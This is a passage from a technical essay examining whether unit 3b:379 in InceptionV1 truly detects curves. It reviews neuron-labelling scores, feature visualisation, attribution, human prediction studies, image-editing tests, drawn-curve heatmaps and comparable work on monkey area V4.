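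Bolukbasi and colleagues also compared these units with random directions, meaning mixtures of all 768 numbers in random proportions. Two people examined each set of ten sentences without knowing how it had been chosen. Both saw a pattern in 80% of the sets for single units and 82% of the sets for random directions, but in only 14% of the sets of random sentences. So the patterns were mostly real, but finding one did not show that the unit was special. Random directions also produce patterns partly because BERT encodes similar sentences in similar ways, so the ten sentences furthest along almost any direction tend to resemble one another, and partly because each collection contains only a narrow range of sentences. The number of patterns found also depended on who was looking, as some people found nearly three times as many per set as others.

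Narrow collections of photographs are also a problem. Clocks presumably appear among the top patches for 3b:379 because ImageNet has many pictures of them. In a collection without clocks, the top patches would probably show some other object with a curved edge, and nobody would have proposed a clock detector. The labelling study avoided relying on the top patches by sampling the whole range of responses, but its patches all came from ImageNet, so it can't rule out that 3b:379 responds to something else in, say, medical scans or satellite images.

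### Choosing labels from a list

Studying ten units took months, which is too slow for a whole network, so researchers have looked for ways to label units automatically. An influential early method, *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017), uses photographs in which people have marked the pixels that belong to each of many concepts. For each unit, the method finds the set of pixels where the response is high, A, and compares it with the set of pixels that belong to each concept, C. The score is the intersection over union (IoU), |A ∩ C| ÷ |A ∪ C|, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no overlap. The unit is labeled with the concept that scores highest.

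The OpenAI team compared its own labels for units in mixed3b with labels from this method. Many units that seemed to detect curves, boundaries or eyes weakly matched some other concept, often an object that such an early layer seemed unlikely to detect. For example, unit 3b:372 best matched "cat", but it appeared to detect whiskers pointing left.

Such a mistake could arise when no concept on the list fits the unit well. If the unit is active on 200 pixels of whiskers and the cat covers 1,000 pixels, the IoU for "cat" is 200 ÷ 1,000, or 0.2. That score is poor, but the unit is still labelled "cat" if no other concept scores higher. Bau and colleagues used concepts for objects, parts, scenes, textures, materials and colours. That list is sensible for later layers, but it has no category for contours, which much of an early layer seems to respond to.

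A longer list of candidate labels raises the chance that one will fit by luck. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) compares labelling a unit to machine learning in reverse. Ordinary training adjusts a network to match fixed labels, while labelling a unit means searching for a label that matches a fixed network. The paper uses this parallel to derive formal guarantees about when a label can be trusted. Researchers should therefore test a label on different images from the ones they used to choose it, just as they test a trained network on new data.

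### Which scores detect a bad label

Even with a good list, the choice of score matters. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, showed that nearly all existing scores compare a unit's activation on each image with whether the concept is present in that image. They tested 18 scores with two checks. The missing labels test deletes half of the concept's labels at random, which imitates a description that is too specific. The extra labels test adds the concept's label to random images until it has twice as many labels, which imitates a description that is too general. A useful score should fall in both tests. To pass, a score had to do so for more than 90% of units, both real ones and simulated ones that matched their concept perfectly.

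The table gives results on real units for some of the scores. It describes precision and recall in full because Oikarinen and colleagues use the two words the other way round, since they treat the description as a prediction of the unit's response.

| Score | Fell when labels were missing | Fell when there were extra labels | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of active images that contain the concept | 98.7% | 0% | Fails |
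| Share of images with the concept that activate the unit | 45.7% | 99.8% | Fails |
| Accuracy (share of all images where unit and concept agree) | 23.8% | 70.4% | Fails |
| Chance that an image with the concept excites the unit more than one without it | 52.8% | 100.0% | Fails |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | Passes |
| Correlation over all images | 99.4% | 99.9% | Passes |
| Correlation over a mixture of top images and random ones | 87.8% | 60.3% | Fails |

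Researchers use the first score when they show people a unit's top images and ask whether a description fits, which is perhaps the most common kind of evaluation. This score doesn't penalize a description for being too general. If every strong response of 3b:379 comes from a curve, it also comes from a contour, so "contour" scores as high as "curve". The second score misses descriptions that are too specific. If the unit responds to all curves, it also responds to the curved rims of all clocks, so "clock rim" gets a perfect score.

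Most of the other failures occur because the concepts are rare. If a concept appears in one image in a thousand, the concept is absent and the unit inactive in nearly all images, so accuracy stays close to 100% even when the few labels that matter are changed. Correlation and IoU perform much better because these images do little or nothing to raise them. IoU's success suggests that Bau and colleagues chose a sound score, and that their mistake about 3b:372 more likely came from the list of concepts.

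Some recent work still relies on scores that fail. *LINE* (2026), a method that uses a language model to describe vision units, reports the score in the fourth row of the table. Its description of one unit, "street sign", scored 0.99 out of 1. Two older methods' labels for the same unit, "lamps" and "aircraft", scored 0.94 and 0.97. The unit may respond to all three, but the score is so high for all of them that it gives little help in choosing between them. *NeuronScope* (2026), which describes mixed units in language models, uses correlation instead. A second model predicts the unit's activations from the description, and the score is the correlation between these predictions and the real activations on held-out text.

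Correlation needs labels for images that don't excite the unit, the same difficulty that stopped the OpenAI team from measuring recall. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) found that paid online raters gave the wrong answer about 13% of the time, even for clear concepts such as lizards. If 100 of 10,000 images contained a lizard, a single rater with that error rate would correctly mark 87 of them and wrongly mark 1,287 others. Taking the majority of three raters would still leave more than four images wrongly marked as lizards for every one marked correctly.

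Their remedy is to use Bayes' rule to account for how rare the concept is. If a concept has a 1% chance of being in an image and raters err independently 13% of the time, two votes out of three raise the probability to only about 6%, while three out of three raise it to about 75%. Oikarinen and colleagues also saved money by favouring images where the unit was active and a cheap automatic model predicted the concept, then correcting for the uneven sampling. Together the two methods cut the cost of their evaluation from an estimated $108,000 to $720. A simpler version that selected images by activation alone did worse, but still far better than uniform sampling. The equal bins in the study of 3b:379 were therefore a reasonable choice, and repeating that study with several labellers for all ten units would now be fairly cheap.

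### A good description can still describe a mixed unit

A score that passes both tests still doesn't measure purity. "Cat faces, fronts of cars or cat legs" could be an almost perfect description of 4e:55 and would then correlate highly with the unit's responses. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) makes this objection to the scores commonly used for sparse autoencoders. A unit with five unrelated meanings can score as well as a unit with one if its description lists all five. A high score therefore shows that the description is accurate, but one still has to check how many different things it lists.

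*Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) tries to measure this more directly. It uses a model that can process both pictures and text to judge, from the images that excite a unit most, whether the unit responds to one visual feature or to several unrelated ones. The paper also checks whether the results depend on the number of images shown. This test would probably identify 4e:55 as a unit that responds to several unrelated features. Because the model sees only the top images, the test is less likely to catch a second function that produces only weak responses, which is the main remaining doubt about 3b:379.

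Researchers also disagree about what it means for a unit to have a single meaning. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* lists five criteria in current use and argues that a unit can meet some of them while failing others. It treats a response to a coherent set of inputs as inconclusive evidence that a unit is pure. On its account, a pure unit corresponds to a single variable that plays a causal role in the network's computation, and splitting it further would not improve the explanation at the chosen level of detail. By that standard, even perfect labels for every patch in ImageNet could not establish whether 3b:379 is pure, because labelling photographs changes neither the curve in the image nor the unit's response to it.

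## Whether curves cause the response

Testing whether curves cause 3b:379 to respond requires changing the curve and measuring the response. The OpenAI team based its causal claim mainly on feature visualisation and attribution. Feature visualisation builds an image from scratch to excite a unit as strongly as possible. Attribution starts from an existing photograph and divides the unit's response among the units in the layer below.

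### How feature visualisation works

Training adjusts a network's weights to suit a fixed set of images. Feature visualisation keeps the weights fixed and adjusts an image. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, set out the version that later studies of InceptionV1 have usually followed. For a single unit, it works like this:

1. Choose the number to increase, called the objective. This can be the unit's value at one position or its average over the whole image.
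2. Start with an image of random noise.
3. Calculate the gradient, which shows for each pixel how much the objective would rise if that pixel's value rose slightly.
4. Change every pixel by a small amount in the direction that raises the objective.
5. Go back to step 3, and repeat for a few thousand rounds.

In each round, gradient ascent replaces the image x with x + η∇a(x), where a(x) is the objective and η is a small step size.

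Without further constraints, the result is an image full of fine noise that excites the unit strongly but looks like nothing in a photograph. Researchers therefore add regularisers to make the image more natural. Some regularisers penalise differences between neighbouring pixels or blur the image a little in each round, which suppresses noise but also genuine edges. Others shift, rotate and resize the image at random before each step, so that only patterns that survive these changes build up. A third approach uses a second network trained on photographs. It gives the most realistic images, but it can be unclear which parts come from the unit and which from the second network.

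Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert mostly relied on random changes to the image. In each of 2,560 rounds, they shifted it by up to 16 pixels, resized it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and shifted it again by up to 8 pixels. They also reduced the fine noise by representing the image as a sum of waves instead of separate pixels.

Gradient ascent tends to find a single pattern, even if the unit responds to several. To look for others, one can make several images at once and reward them for being different. For each image, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert took the responses of all the units in a layer and calculated a table G. Its entry Gᵢⱼ is the response of unit i times the response of unit j, added up over all positions. The diversity term is

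C = −Σ cos(Gₐ, G_b), summed over all pairs of different images a and b,

where cos is the cosine similarity, which equals 1 when two tables are proportional. Because G adds up over positions, it records which features occur together but not where they are. Drawing the same arc in another corner of the image therefore earns little or no reward.

The diversity term can change a unit's label. For unit 143 in layer 4a, simple optimisation produced eyes and downward curves, which suggested a detector for the tops of dogs' heads. With the diversity term, some images had no eyes and one had upward curves, so fur texture seemed a better description. The photographs that excited the unit broadly fit this description, including one of a spoon with a colour and texture similar to dog fur. However, making the images differ can also add irrelevant details, and *Feature Visualization* gives eyes as an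 example.

### The argument from synthesised images

In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues argued that feature visualisation establishes a causal link between curves and the response. We can set out their argument in three steps:

1. Everything in the finished image is there because it raised the unit's response.
2. The finished image shows a curve.
3. Therefore, curves raise the unit's response.

Gradient ascent is better than photographs for testing what excites a unit. A photograph of a clock contains hands whether or not they excite the unit, but gradient ascent favors hands only if they do.

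Step 1 is not strictly true, because the regularisers also shape the image. This matters most for the hypothesis that the unit detects angles. Smoothing tends to round sharp corners, so the ideal image for an angle detector might look curved. Regularisers don't put curves into every image, though, since feature visualisation produces cat faces and car fronts for 4e:55. A better control would be to use the same settings on a unit that prefers sharp corners and check that the corners stay sharp.

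Step 1 also has a subtler problem. Each change to the image raised the response given how the rest of the image looked at the time, so a detail that helped in round 50 may contribute nothing by round 2,560. One could test this by erasing parts of the finished image and measuring the response again.

Step 2 is true but incomplete. The images for the curve units also have strongly contrasting colours on the two sides of the curve and short lines perpendicular to it. The argument applies equally to these features, so it supports only the claim that the combination excites the unit. It can't show how much of the response is due to the curve. Drawn arcs are more useful here, because an experimenter can leave out the colour and the perpendicular lines.

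Even if we accept both premises, the image shows only that a certain curve, in certain surroundings, is sufficient to excite the unit. It doesn't show that a curve is necessary, just as an image of a cat that excites unit 4e:55 doesn't show that a cat is necessary to excite that unit.

Finally, a curve in a synthesised image has different surroundings from a curve in a photograph. *Feature Visualization* describes a trade-off in how strongly to regularise synthesised images. Weak regularisers avoid misleading correlations but produce images less connected to how the network normally operates. Strong ones produce more realistic images but can bring the correlations back. If a realistic image of a clock rim also has clock hands, we can't tell from that image alone whether the rim or the hands cause the response.

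### Tracing the response to a photograph

Attribution avoids unnatural images by explaining the response to a real photograph. Since a pre-activation is a weighted sum plus a bias, each product w × x is the contribution of one input. Suppose, for example, that only three units in the layer below, mixed3a, are active:

| Unit in mixed3a | Activation | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller curve, same orientation | 50 | 4 | 200 |
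| Line along the curve | 30 | 2 | 60 |
| Curve facing the opposite way | 10 | −6 | −60 |

If the bias is −100, the pre-activation is 200 + 60 − 60 − 100 = 100. This decomposition is exact, whereas many other attribution methods have to approximate because they trace a response through several layers at once.

The curve units in InceptionV1 are in the 5×5 branch, which first compresses the output of mixed3a into fewer channels and applies a ReLU to them. The sum is exact for these compressed channels. But to get a single weight for each unit in mixed3a, the OpenAI team multiplied the two sets of weights together. Olah and colleagues acknowledged that this ignores the ReLU in between.

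A list of contributions from hundreds of units is hard to read, so the team turned it into an image. They used feature visualisation to make one that excites each unit in mixed3a in proportion to the size of its contribution, ignoring the sign. The image therefore includes features that reduced the response as well as features that raised it.

The team answered the clock hypothesis with these pictures, which indicated that the curves in the patches caused the response. If the unit were responding to the hands or numerals, units that detect those shapes should have contributed the most.

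The reliability of this answer depends on how well we understand the units in mixed3a. Attribution can show that a unit contributed 200, but not what that unit responds to. If the "smaller curve" unit in the example also responded to clock numerals, the 200 might come from a numeral. Drawing the contributions as a picture doesn't solve this, because feature visualisation shows what excites the lower units most, which may not be what excited them in this photograph. A researcher can repeat the analysis layer by layer down to the pixels, but each layer adds more units to interpret.

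Attribution also describes only the unaltered photograph. Painting out the clock's rim would deactivate some units in mixed3a and activate others. The contributions to the original response don't predict what the newly activated units would do.

### How well people can predict a unit's response

If feature visualisation reveals what a unit responds to, people who have seen the images should be able to predict the unit's responses to new photographs. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested this on InceptionV1 in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. They showed participants nine images that strongly excited a unit and nine that had the opposite effect. The participants then saw two new photographs, one from each end of the unit's range of responses, and chose the one they thought would excite it.

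In the main experiment, ten participants answered correctly 82% of the time with synthesised example images and 92% of the time with photographs. They also answered about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. Without examples, participants' accuracy was close to the 50% expected from guessing. In another experiment, with 23 participants, people who knew about neural networks did no better than people who did not. When participants saw only one example, accuracy was still higher with photographs (73%) than with synthesised images (65%). Choosing units that experts considered especially easy to interpret made no significant difference.

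So synthesised images contain useful information, but photographs contain more of what this task requires. Photographs aren't necessarily better evidence of what causes the unit to respond, though. A participant who sees nine clocks and then picks the photograph with a clock in it will often be right, whether the unit responds to the rim, the hands or the numerals. Borowski and colleagues defended the task by arguing that we explain a unit mainly to understand how it behaves on natural images. That is reasonable if the aim is prediction, but people can also predict well from a feature that is only correlated with the one that causes the response.

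Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, designed a task that comes closer to the causal question. They took photographs that strongly excited a unit, made two copies of each, and covered part of each copy with a plain square 90 pixels wide. They placed the square where it reduced the response most in one copy and where the response stayed highest in the other. Participants had to choose the copy that excited the unit more. Knowing only that the unit responds to pictures of dogs helps little, because both copies show the same dog.

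The experiment included 323 people recruited online, as well as two of the researchers. There were five conditions, which differed only in the examples that participants saw first:

| Examples | Accuracy of online participants |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| Synthesised images | about 67% |
| Photographs, a mixture of both kinds, or photographs blurred except for the important part | 66–67% |

All the examples helped a little, and no kind was significantly better than another. The two researchers did only slightly better than the online participants. Simple rules that ignored the unit, such as choosing the copy where the main object was still visible, reached 63% accuracy.

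These results are weak for a method that is supposed to isolate causes, but they provide little evidence about curve detectors in particular. Zimmermann and colleagues took their units from the 3×3 and pooling branches, so they can't have included any of the curve detectors in 3b. The square was also almost exactly as wide as the 91-pixel receptive field of 3b:379, so it could hide everything the unit receives at one position but could not separate a curve from the marks along it. A plain square also adds four straight edges and four corners, which is a drawback when the unit responds to contours.

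A larger study suggests that the examples help even less when responses are not extreme. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, used the task from the 2020 experiments to compare nine networks, collecting more than 130,000 answers about 767 units. None of the newer networks was easier to interpret than InceptionV1, and photographs helped more than synthesised images for every one of them. For two of the networks, the researchers then replaced the most extreme test photographs with ones around the 99th percentile of activation. Accuracy fell sharply when the examples were photographs, and almost to the level of guessing when they were synthesised images.

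This last result is the most relevant to 3b:379, which responds weakly far more often than strongly. An image that shows what the unit responds to most strongly may be a poor guide to its typical responses. However, all three studies average over units of very different kinds. Borowski and colleagues noticed that the easier units seemed to respond to clear shapes or parts of objects. Curve detectors would probably be among the easier units, although none of the studies reports results for them.

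### Whether the network treats synthesised images like photographs

People may also struggle because the network processes synthesised images and photographs differently. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) tested this on the units in InceptionV1's last layer, each of which stands for one category. They reasoned that a good synthesised image for "cat" should activate roughly the same units in earlier layers as a photograph of a cat.

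For each layer, they measured the correlation between the activations produced by two images. Let s be the average correlation between synthesised images of a category and photographs of it. The correlation between photographs of the same category, s₁, sets an upper limit, and the correlation between photographs of different categories, s₀, sets a baseline. The score is

(s − s₀) ÷ (s₁ − s₀),

which is 1 if the network processes a synthesised cat like a photographed cat, and 0 if the two have no more in common than a cat and an aeroplane. The score was close to 0 for the first two-thirds of the layers and rose in the last third. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that these visualisations do not explain how the network processes natural images.

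Layer 3b is in the part of the network where the score was near 0, but this doesn't show that the images for curve units are misleading. The test used images for whole categories, and a synthesised cat might activate the "cat" unit by an unusual route even if a synthesised curve activates 3b:379 by the normal one. There are also far fewer layers before 3b than before the "cat" unit in which the routes could separate. And in an early layer, photographs of cats may be barely more similar to each other than to photographs of aeroplanes, in which case the score is a ratio of two small differences.

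A researcher could easily adapt the test to 3b:379 by recording the activations in mixed3a for the unit's synthesised image, for photographs of curves that excite it strongly, and for unrelated patches. If the activations for the synthesised image resembled those for the photographs of curves, that would support the argument in *Zoom In*. If they did not, the unit could reach a high value in at least two ways, and the synthesised image would show only the less natural one.

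Geirhos and colleagues also proved a limit on what feature visualisation can guarantee. Suppose a unit's response to an image ranges from 0 to 1. Feature visualisation finds, at best, the images with the highest and lowest responses. Someone who knew only these could guess 0.5 for any new image and be wrong by at most 0.5. No method of prediction can guarantee a smaller error, even for someone who knows that a neural network computes the responses. This is because another unit could have the same two extreme images but respond differently enough to other images to make the prediction fail.

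For instance, one unit might respond less as a curve becomes flatter, while another might respond fully to one synthesised arc, hardly at all to ordinary curves and fairly strongly to fur. If the same images produce the highest and lowest responses in both units, feature visualisation can't distinguish them. Among the types of function the researchers examined, only very simple ones, such as a straight-line function of a single number, allowed accurate predictions.

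The theorem rules out a guarantee based on the extreme images alone, but it doesn't show that real units behave as erratically as the worst case. The OpenAI team also knew far more about 3b:379 than its two extreme images, including all its weights and its responses to photographs at every level of activation. Photographs have a similar limitation, since no finite collection of them determines what an arbitrary function does on other inputs.

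Geirhos and colleagues also showed that someone with access to a network can make its visualisations misleading while hardly changing its behaviour on photographs. They recommended combining feature visualisation with dataset examples, and using it to explore what a unit might do but not to confirm what the unit does.

Defenders of the method largely agree with the second recommendation. *Feature Visualization* had already warned in 2017 that the method would never give a complete understanding by itself. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues used synthesised images to establish the causal link, and dataset examples to show how the unit behaves in practice and whether it responds to anything else.

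Combining photographs with synthesised images could help because they mislead in different ways. Photographs contain correlated objects and synthesised images contain unnatural patterns, so something that appears in both is less likely to be an artefact of either method. For 3b:379, curves appear in both, while clocks are prominent only in the photographs. In the critics' 2021 experiment, however, participants did no better with a mixture of images than with one kind. But the OpenAI team had months, whereas these participants had only nine examples and a few seconds per question.

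The combination seems good enough to reject the clock hypothesis. It is less useful for rejecting rival hypotheses about features that appear in both kinds of image, such as the lines perpendicular to the curve in the synthesised images and on the rims of the clocks.

### Editing photographs

A stronger test would compare two photographs that are identical except for the curve. The effect of the curve is z(x) − z(x′), where z is the unit's pre-activation, x is the photograph with the curve and x′ is the one without it. Removing curves from patches that excite the unit tests whether it needs a curve to respond, and adding curves to patches that do not excite it tests whether a curve is sufficient in natural surroundings. Both tests matter because a unit can respond to more than one thing. Adding cats to photographs would excite 4e:55, for example, but removing cats from photographs of cars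 would not stop its response, because it also responds to cars.

Until recently, making many convincing edits to images would have been slow. Image-editing models can now make them from written instructions, and several groups have used these models to test what a system responds to.

One example is MAIA, which Rott Shaham and colleagues introduced in 2024. It is an agent that describes units, built from a language model that can look at images, write code and use tools. The version in *AnyBottle* (2026) can retrieve the photographs that excite a unit most, generate new images from a description, edit existing ones and measure the unit's response to any of them. It runs experiments of one to three images at a time, revises its hypothesis after each, and must answer within 25 rounds. To test whether a unit detects clocks, for example, it could remove the hands from a picture of a clock and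 check whether the response falls.

*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) describes a successor to MAIA that can write more flexible experiments. It can edit an image to produce a controlled counterfactual, a version with one thing changed.

These agents are not yet fully reliable. When *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) compared MAIA with other methods on two image classifiers, MAIA gave no description for about 30 units in the first run and had to be run again on them. Some alternative language models could not run the procedure because they failed to write working code or lost track of the images. An agent also chooses which experiments to run, so, like a person, it can stop too early and never test images with the perpendicular lines removed.

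The clearest result about the value of edited images comes from neuroscience. *From Activation to Specificity* (2026) presents BrainTRACE, a system for finding regions of the human brain that represent a given concept. It generates images that contain the concept, edited versions without it, and images of other things that often occur with it. A model then predicts how each region would respond. Many regions that responded strongly to a concept were not specific to it, and without the edited images, a large fraction of the apparent discoveries would have been false. The study used predicted responses rather than new brain recordings, and it tested brain regions rather than individual units in a vision network. Still, sceptics about curve detectors worry about the same mistake, which is treating a strong response as proof of what caused it.

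Edited images can be misleading if the editor changes more than it should. An editor told to straighten the rim of a bowl might also alter the lighting or the texture of the table. *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026), which studies models that answer questions about pictures, includes a check for this. One model locates the object that the editor should change, and another marks its exact pixels. The edit passes only if the marked region changes enough and the rest of the image changes very little.

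### A test for 3b:379

The same methods would work on 3b:379, and the unit's small receptive field makes the test easier, because only unwanted changes inside it matter.

Simply erasing the curve would remove too much at once, so the edits have to change one property at a time. For a patch that shows part of a clock, the main hypotheses predict different results:

| Edit | Curve detector | Clock detector | Oriented-edge detector | Detector of edges with perpendicular lines |
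|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straighten the rim, keeping its colours and marks | Large fall | Little change if it still looks like a clock | Little change or a rise | Little change |
| Remove the hands and numerals | Little change | Large fall | Little change | Little change |
| Remove the minute marks | Small fall | Small fall | Little change | Large fall |

To test the angle hypothesis, one could replace the arc with two straight edges that meet at a corner. Each edit should also have a control, such as a change of similar size to another part of the patch, because the OpenAI team found that barely visible changes to drawn curves could alter the response considerably. For the same reason, averaging the results from several versions of each edit, made with different editing models, would be better than relying on a single pair of images.

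The patches that Cammarata labelled would be a good starting point, and the most informative might be those he called "unrelated" but that still excited the unit. Editing them could independently test the team's view that many contain faint arcs. If straightening the supposed arc removes the response, the "unrelated" label was probably wrong. If the response remains, the unit was responding to something else in the patch.

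If a researcher uses attribution to find the pixels that matter most to a unit's response and then erases them, the response will almost certainly fall, whatever those pixels show. For this to reveal anything about curves, people who don't know the unit's responses would have to judge whether the erased part was an arc.

Nobody appears to have published a test like this on 3b:379 or the other nine curve detectors. The OpenAI team rotated photographs, but that turns everything in the patch along with the curve. It changed the curve itself most precisely in drawings, where it could set the radius and angle exactly, but the drawings lacked the natural surroundings of a photograph.

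## How wide a range of curves the units accept

Drawn curves are especially useful for testing generality, the claim that a unit responds to nearly all curves in its preferred orientation. Clear curves are rare in photographs and aren't labeled with their radius or angle, so the OpenAI team drew its own. The team considered the results its most compelling evidence for generality.

### Drawing curves

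The team's drawing program varied orientation and curvature. Curvature is 1/r, where r is the radius, so it is zero for a straight line and large for a tight bend. For each unit, the team plotted the responses as a heatmap, with orientation on the horizontal axis and the nearly straight curves at the top.

The heatmaps show responses in standard deviations above the unit's average on ImageNet. The strongest responses reached 24 standard deviations, and came from drawings with an orientation and curvature similar to those of the curve in the unit's synthesised image. Two quite different methods therefore gave similar results.

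The unit's responses don't follow a bell curve, which would make a value of 24 standard deviations practically impossible. Suppose that the 11% of patches that excite 3b:379 exactly follow the exponential distribution described earlier, with a mean of m, and that the other patches count as zero. The standard deviation is then about 0.46m, and the best drawings reach about 11m. About one patch in 570,000 would excite the unit that much. ImageNet's 1.2 million training images contain nearly a billion patches, so more than a thousand should match the best drawing. The exponential fit may not hold so far out, but the estimate suggests that a simple drawing can excite the unit as much as the most exciting photographs do without being wildly outside its normal range.

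The team also drew filled shapes and coloured ones. It reported that these confirmed what the photographs had suggested about colour and lighting having little effect on the units' responses. This is compatible with the units responding slightly more strongly when the colour changes across the curve. For example, a unit can respond equally to a red ball and a blue ball on green grass, but less to a green ball.

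The curve detectors also respond to a wide range of radii. This may be partly because some units two layers below mixed3b respond most strongly to several small curves nested inside one another, all at the same orientation but with increasing radii. The team believed that these units help the later curve detectors respond to curves of different sizes.

### Why the heatmaps form triangles

The region of strong response in each heatmap is roughly a triangle because of the geometry of arcs. It is narrow at the top, where the curves are almost straight, and widens as the curves become tighter.

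The direction of an arc of length L and radius r changes by L/r radians from one end to the other. An arc 60 pixels long with a radius of 60 pixels turns through 1 radian, or about 57 degrees. An arc of the same length with a radius of 240 pixels turns through only 0.25 radians, or about 14 degrees.

Now suppose that a unit responds whenever some part of the arc runs in its preferred direction. One could rotate the tighter arc through 57 degrees before no part of it did, but the gentler arc through only 14. If the unit also tolerates a small error in direction, the range of orientations that excite it is

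width = w₀ + L/r,

where w₀ is the range for a straight line. For arcs of a fixed length, the width grows in proportion to the curvature, which produces a triangle with a slightly blunt tip. A full circle has L = 2πr and contains every direction, so its orientation makes no difference.

The triangle therefore doesn't mean that the unit is insensitive to the orientation of tight curves. It also isn't evidence for a curve detector, because a detector of short straight edges would produce a triangle too. But an edge detector should respond most at the tip of the triangle, where the whole contour runs in its preferred direction, whereas 3b:379 responds most to clearly bent curves. An edge detector should also respond equally to arcs that bulge upwards and downwards, since both are horizontal in the middle, but curves facing the opposite way strongly inhibit 3b:379.

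### Edges, angles and rounded corners

Straight edges still excite the curve units somewhat, within a narrow range of orientations. The team correctly pointed out that a straight edge can be seen as a curve with an infinite radius, but the units' response to straight edges again raises the suspicion that any shape with the right orientation will excite them.

To test this, the team drew angles made of two straight lines and varied them much as it had varied the curves. The responses formed two bands. In each band, one of the two lines was aligned with the tangent of the unit's preferred curve. The bands touched where the angle as a whole most resembled that curve, and the response was strongest there. The unit also responded, but more weakly, when one line was aligned and the other, which inhibits the unit, pointed outwards instead of inwards.

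The team then rounded the corner in steps until it became an arc. The strongest response rose at every step, and the gap between the two bands gradually filled in to form a triangle. The geometry of arcs also explains this, because a sharp corner contains only two directions and rounding it adds the directions in between.

The rising response is strong evidence against the angle hypothesis, which predicts a fall. It is less decisive about whether the unit detects curves or something broader. A unit that responded according to how much of the contour in a patch matched an arc template would also produce all of the results above. A straight edge would match part of the template, a well-placed angle would match more, and an arc would match best. Such a unit could be called a graded curve detector, or a detector of contours that roughly follow an arc.

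The choice matters because partial matches may be much more common than good ones. If a straight edge produced a fifth of the response of a clear arc but appeared ten times as often, edges would account for twice as much of the unit's total activation. "Curve detector" would then describe the unit's strongest responses well but its typical ones poorly. The drawings can't show how often each kind of match occurs, and the labels on the photographs group straight edges with other patches that have no curve.

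Besides angles, the same series of drawings could include arcs broken into dots, wavy lines with the right average curvature, or short lines scattered along an invisible arc. If the scattered lines excited the unit as much as a continuous curve did, the unit would be responding to the arrangement of edges rather than to a contour.

### Small changes with large effects

The triangles contain fine streaks, which the team called wisps, where a barely perceptible change in a curve's orientation or curvature can change the response by several standard deviations. The team concluded that curve detectors are fragile, and saw the same problem in other families of units, as early as the edge detectors in the second layer.

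On the assumptions used earlier, three standard deviations are about 1.4 times the unit's average activation among the patches that excite it. A visual change that a person hardly notices can therefore alter the unit's activation by more than its typical response to a photograph. This matters little for a curve near the peak, where the response might fall from 24 standard deviations to 21, but it could reduce the activation to zero for a curve that excites the unit less.

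We should therefore be careful about calling the units invariant. A unit is strictly invariant to a change T if its response a(Tx) is about equal to a(x) for every patch x. It is weakly invariant if its average response over many patches stays about the same after the change. The tests of colour and fill support weak invariance, which is enough to show that the unit accepts many kinds of curve, but not to predict its response to one particular curve.

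The team varied only two properties, and an image has thousands of pixels that could be altered, so it expected that there were more damaging changes to find. Tiny, deliberately chosen changes to an image, called adversarial perturbations, can make a whole network misclassify it. The team suggested studying how such changes affect single units in early layers, whose connections are the easiest to trace.

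A real curve detector can be unreliable, so fragility doesn't mean that the units detect something other than curves. Streaks that lined up with some other property of the drawings would be more troubling. To check where the streaks come from, one could draw each curve many times with tiny shifts in position and average the responses. If the streaks disappeared, they would probably come from the way the network samples the image.

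### Shape experiments in monkeys

This method comes from neuroscience, where much of the work on curves concerns V4, an area midway along the pathway that monkeys use to recognise objects. Pasupathy (2006) described V4 neurons with strong, systematic tuning for the orientation and sharpness of angles and curves shown on their own.

To study larger shapes, Pasupathy and Connor (2001) combined convex and concave pieces of boundary into 51 closed outlines and showed most of them at several rotations, for a total of more than 360 images. *The Roles of Endstopped and Curvature Tuned Computations in a Hierarchical Representation*, which compares a computer model with their recordings from 109 neurons, notes that each neuron responded to very different shapes. For most neurons, the effective shapes shared a similar piece of boundary in the same place. For instance, a neuron might respond to shapes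 with a concave curve on the right, almost regardless of the rest of the outline.

Pasupathy and Connor described each neuron by the curvature it preferred and the position of that curvature on the shape. They reported in *Shape Representation in Area V4* that this description fitted the responses much better than one based on the orientation of edges or of the whole shape. The comparison was fair to the edge hypothesis because both descriptions were tested against the same measurements. A similar comparison would be easy to run on the heatmaps of 3b:379.

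Later recordings suggest that neurons that prefer curves also respond to imperfect ones. In *Curvature-processing domains in primate V4*, ten neighbouring neurons that preferred circles all responded at least modestly to hexagons, and three responded modestly to right angles. In *Representation of Natural Contours by a Neural Population in Monkey V4*, 178 of 330 neurons were tuned to at least one feature of a contour. Of these, 59 were tuned to more than one, most often curvature and closure (whether the contour encloses a region). Only 11 were tuned to both curvature and orientation, the combination that defines a curve detector in InceptionV1.

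Experiments that use drawings can test only the shapes that somebody thought to draw. Sharpee, Kouh and Reynolds (2013), in *Trade-off between curvature tuning and position invariance in visual area V4*, used natural films instead. They recorded each neuron's responses to about 30,000 frames on average, then estimated which patterns affected its firing and how far those patterns could move without losing their effect. Of 109 neurons, 36 had no tolerance for changes in position, 57 had limited tolerance, and 16 were best described as having unlimited tolerance.

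Among the 57 neurons with limited tolerance, 38 had preferred patterns that a curved set of stripes described well. The neurons that preferred tighter curves tolerated smaller shifts. Sharpee and colleagues found no such link when they ran the same analysis on simulated neurons whose preferred curvature and tolerance were unrelated, so their method probably didn't create it. However, their curvature estimates were less reliable for the tightest curves, so the comparison leaves out some neurons.

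This is a reason not to treat generality as a single quantity, since a unit might accept many radii but few positions, or the reverse. The heatmaps for the curve detectors have axes for orientation and curvature but not position, so they can't show whether InceptionV1 has a similar trade-off.

### The same shapes shown to AlexNet

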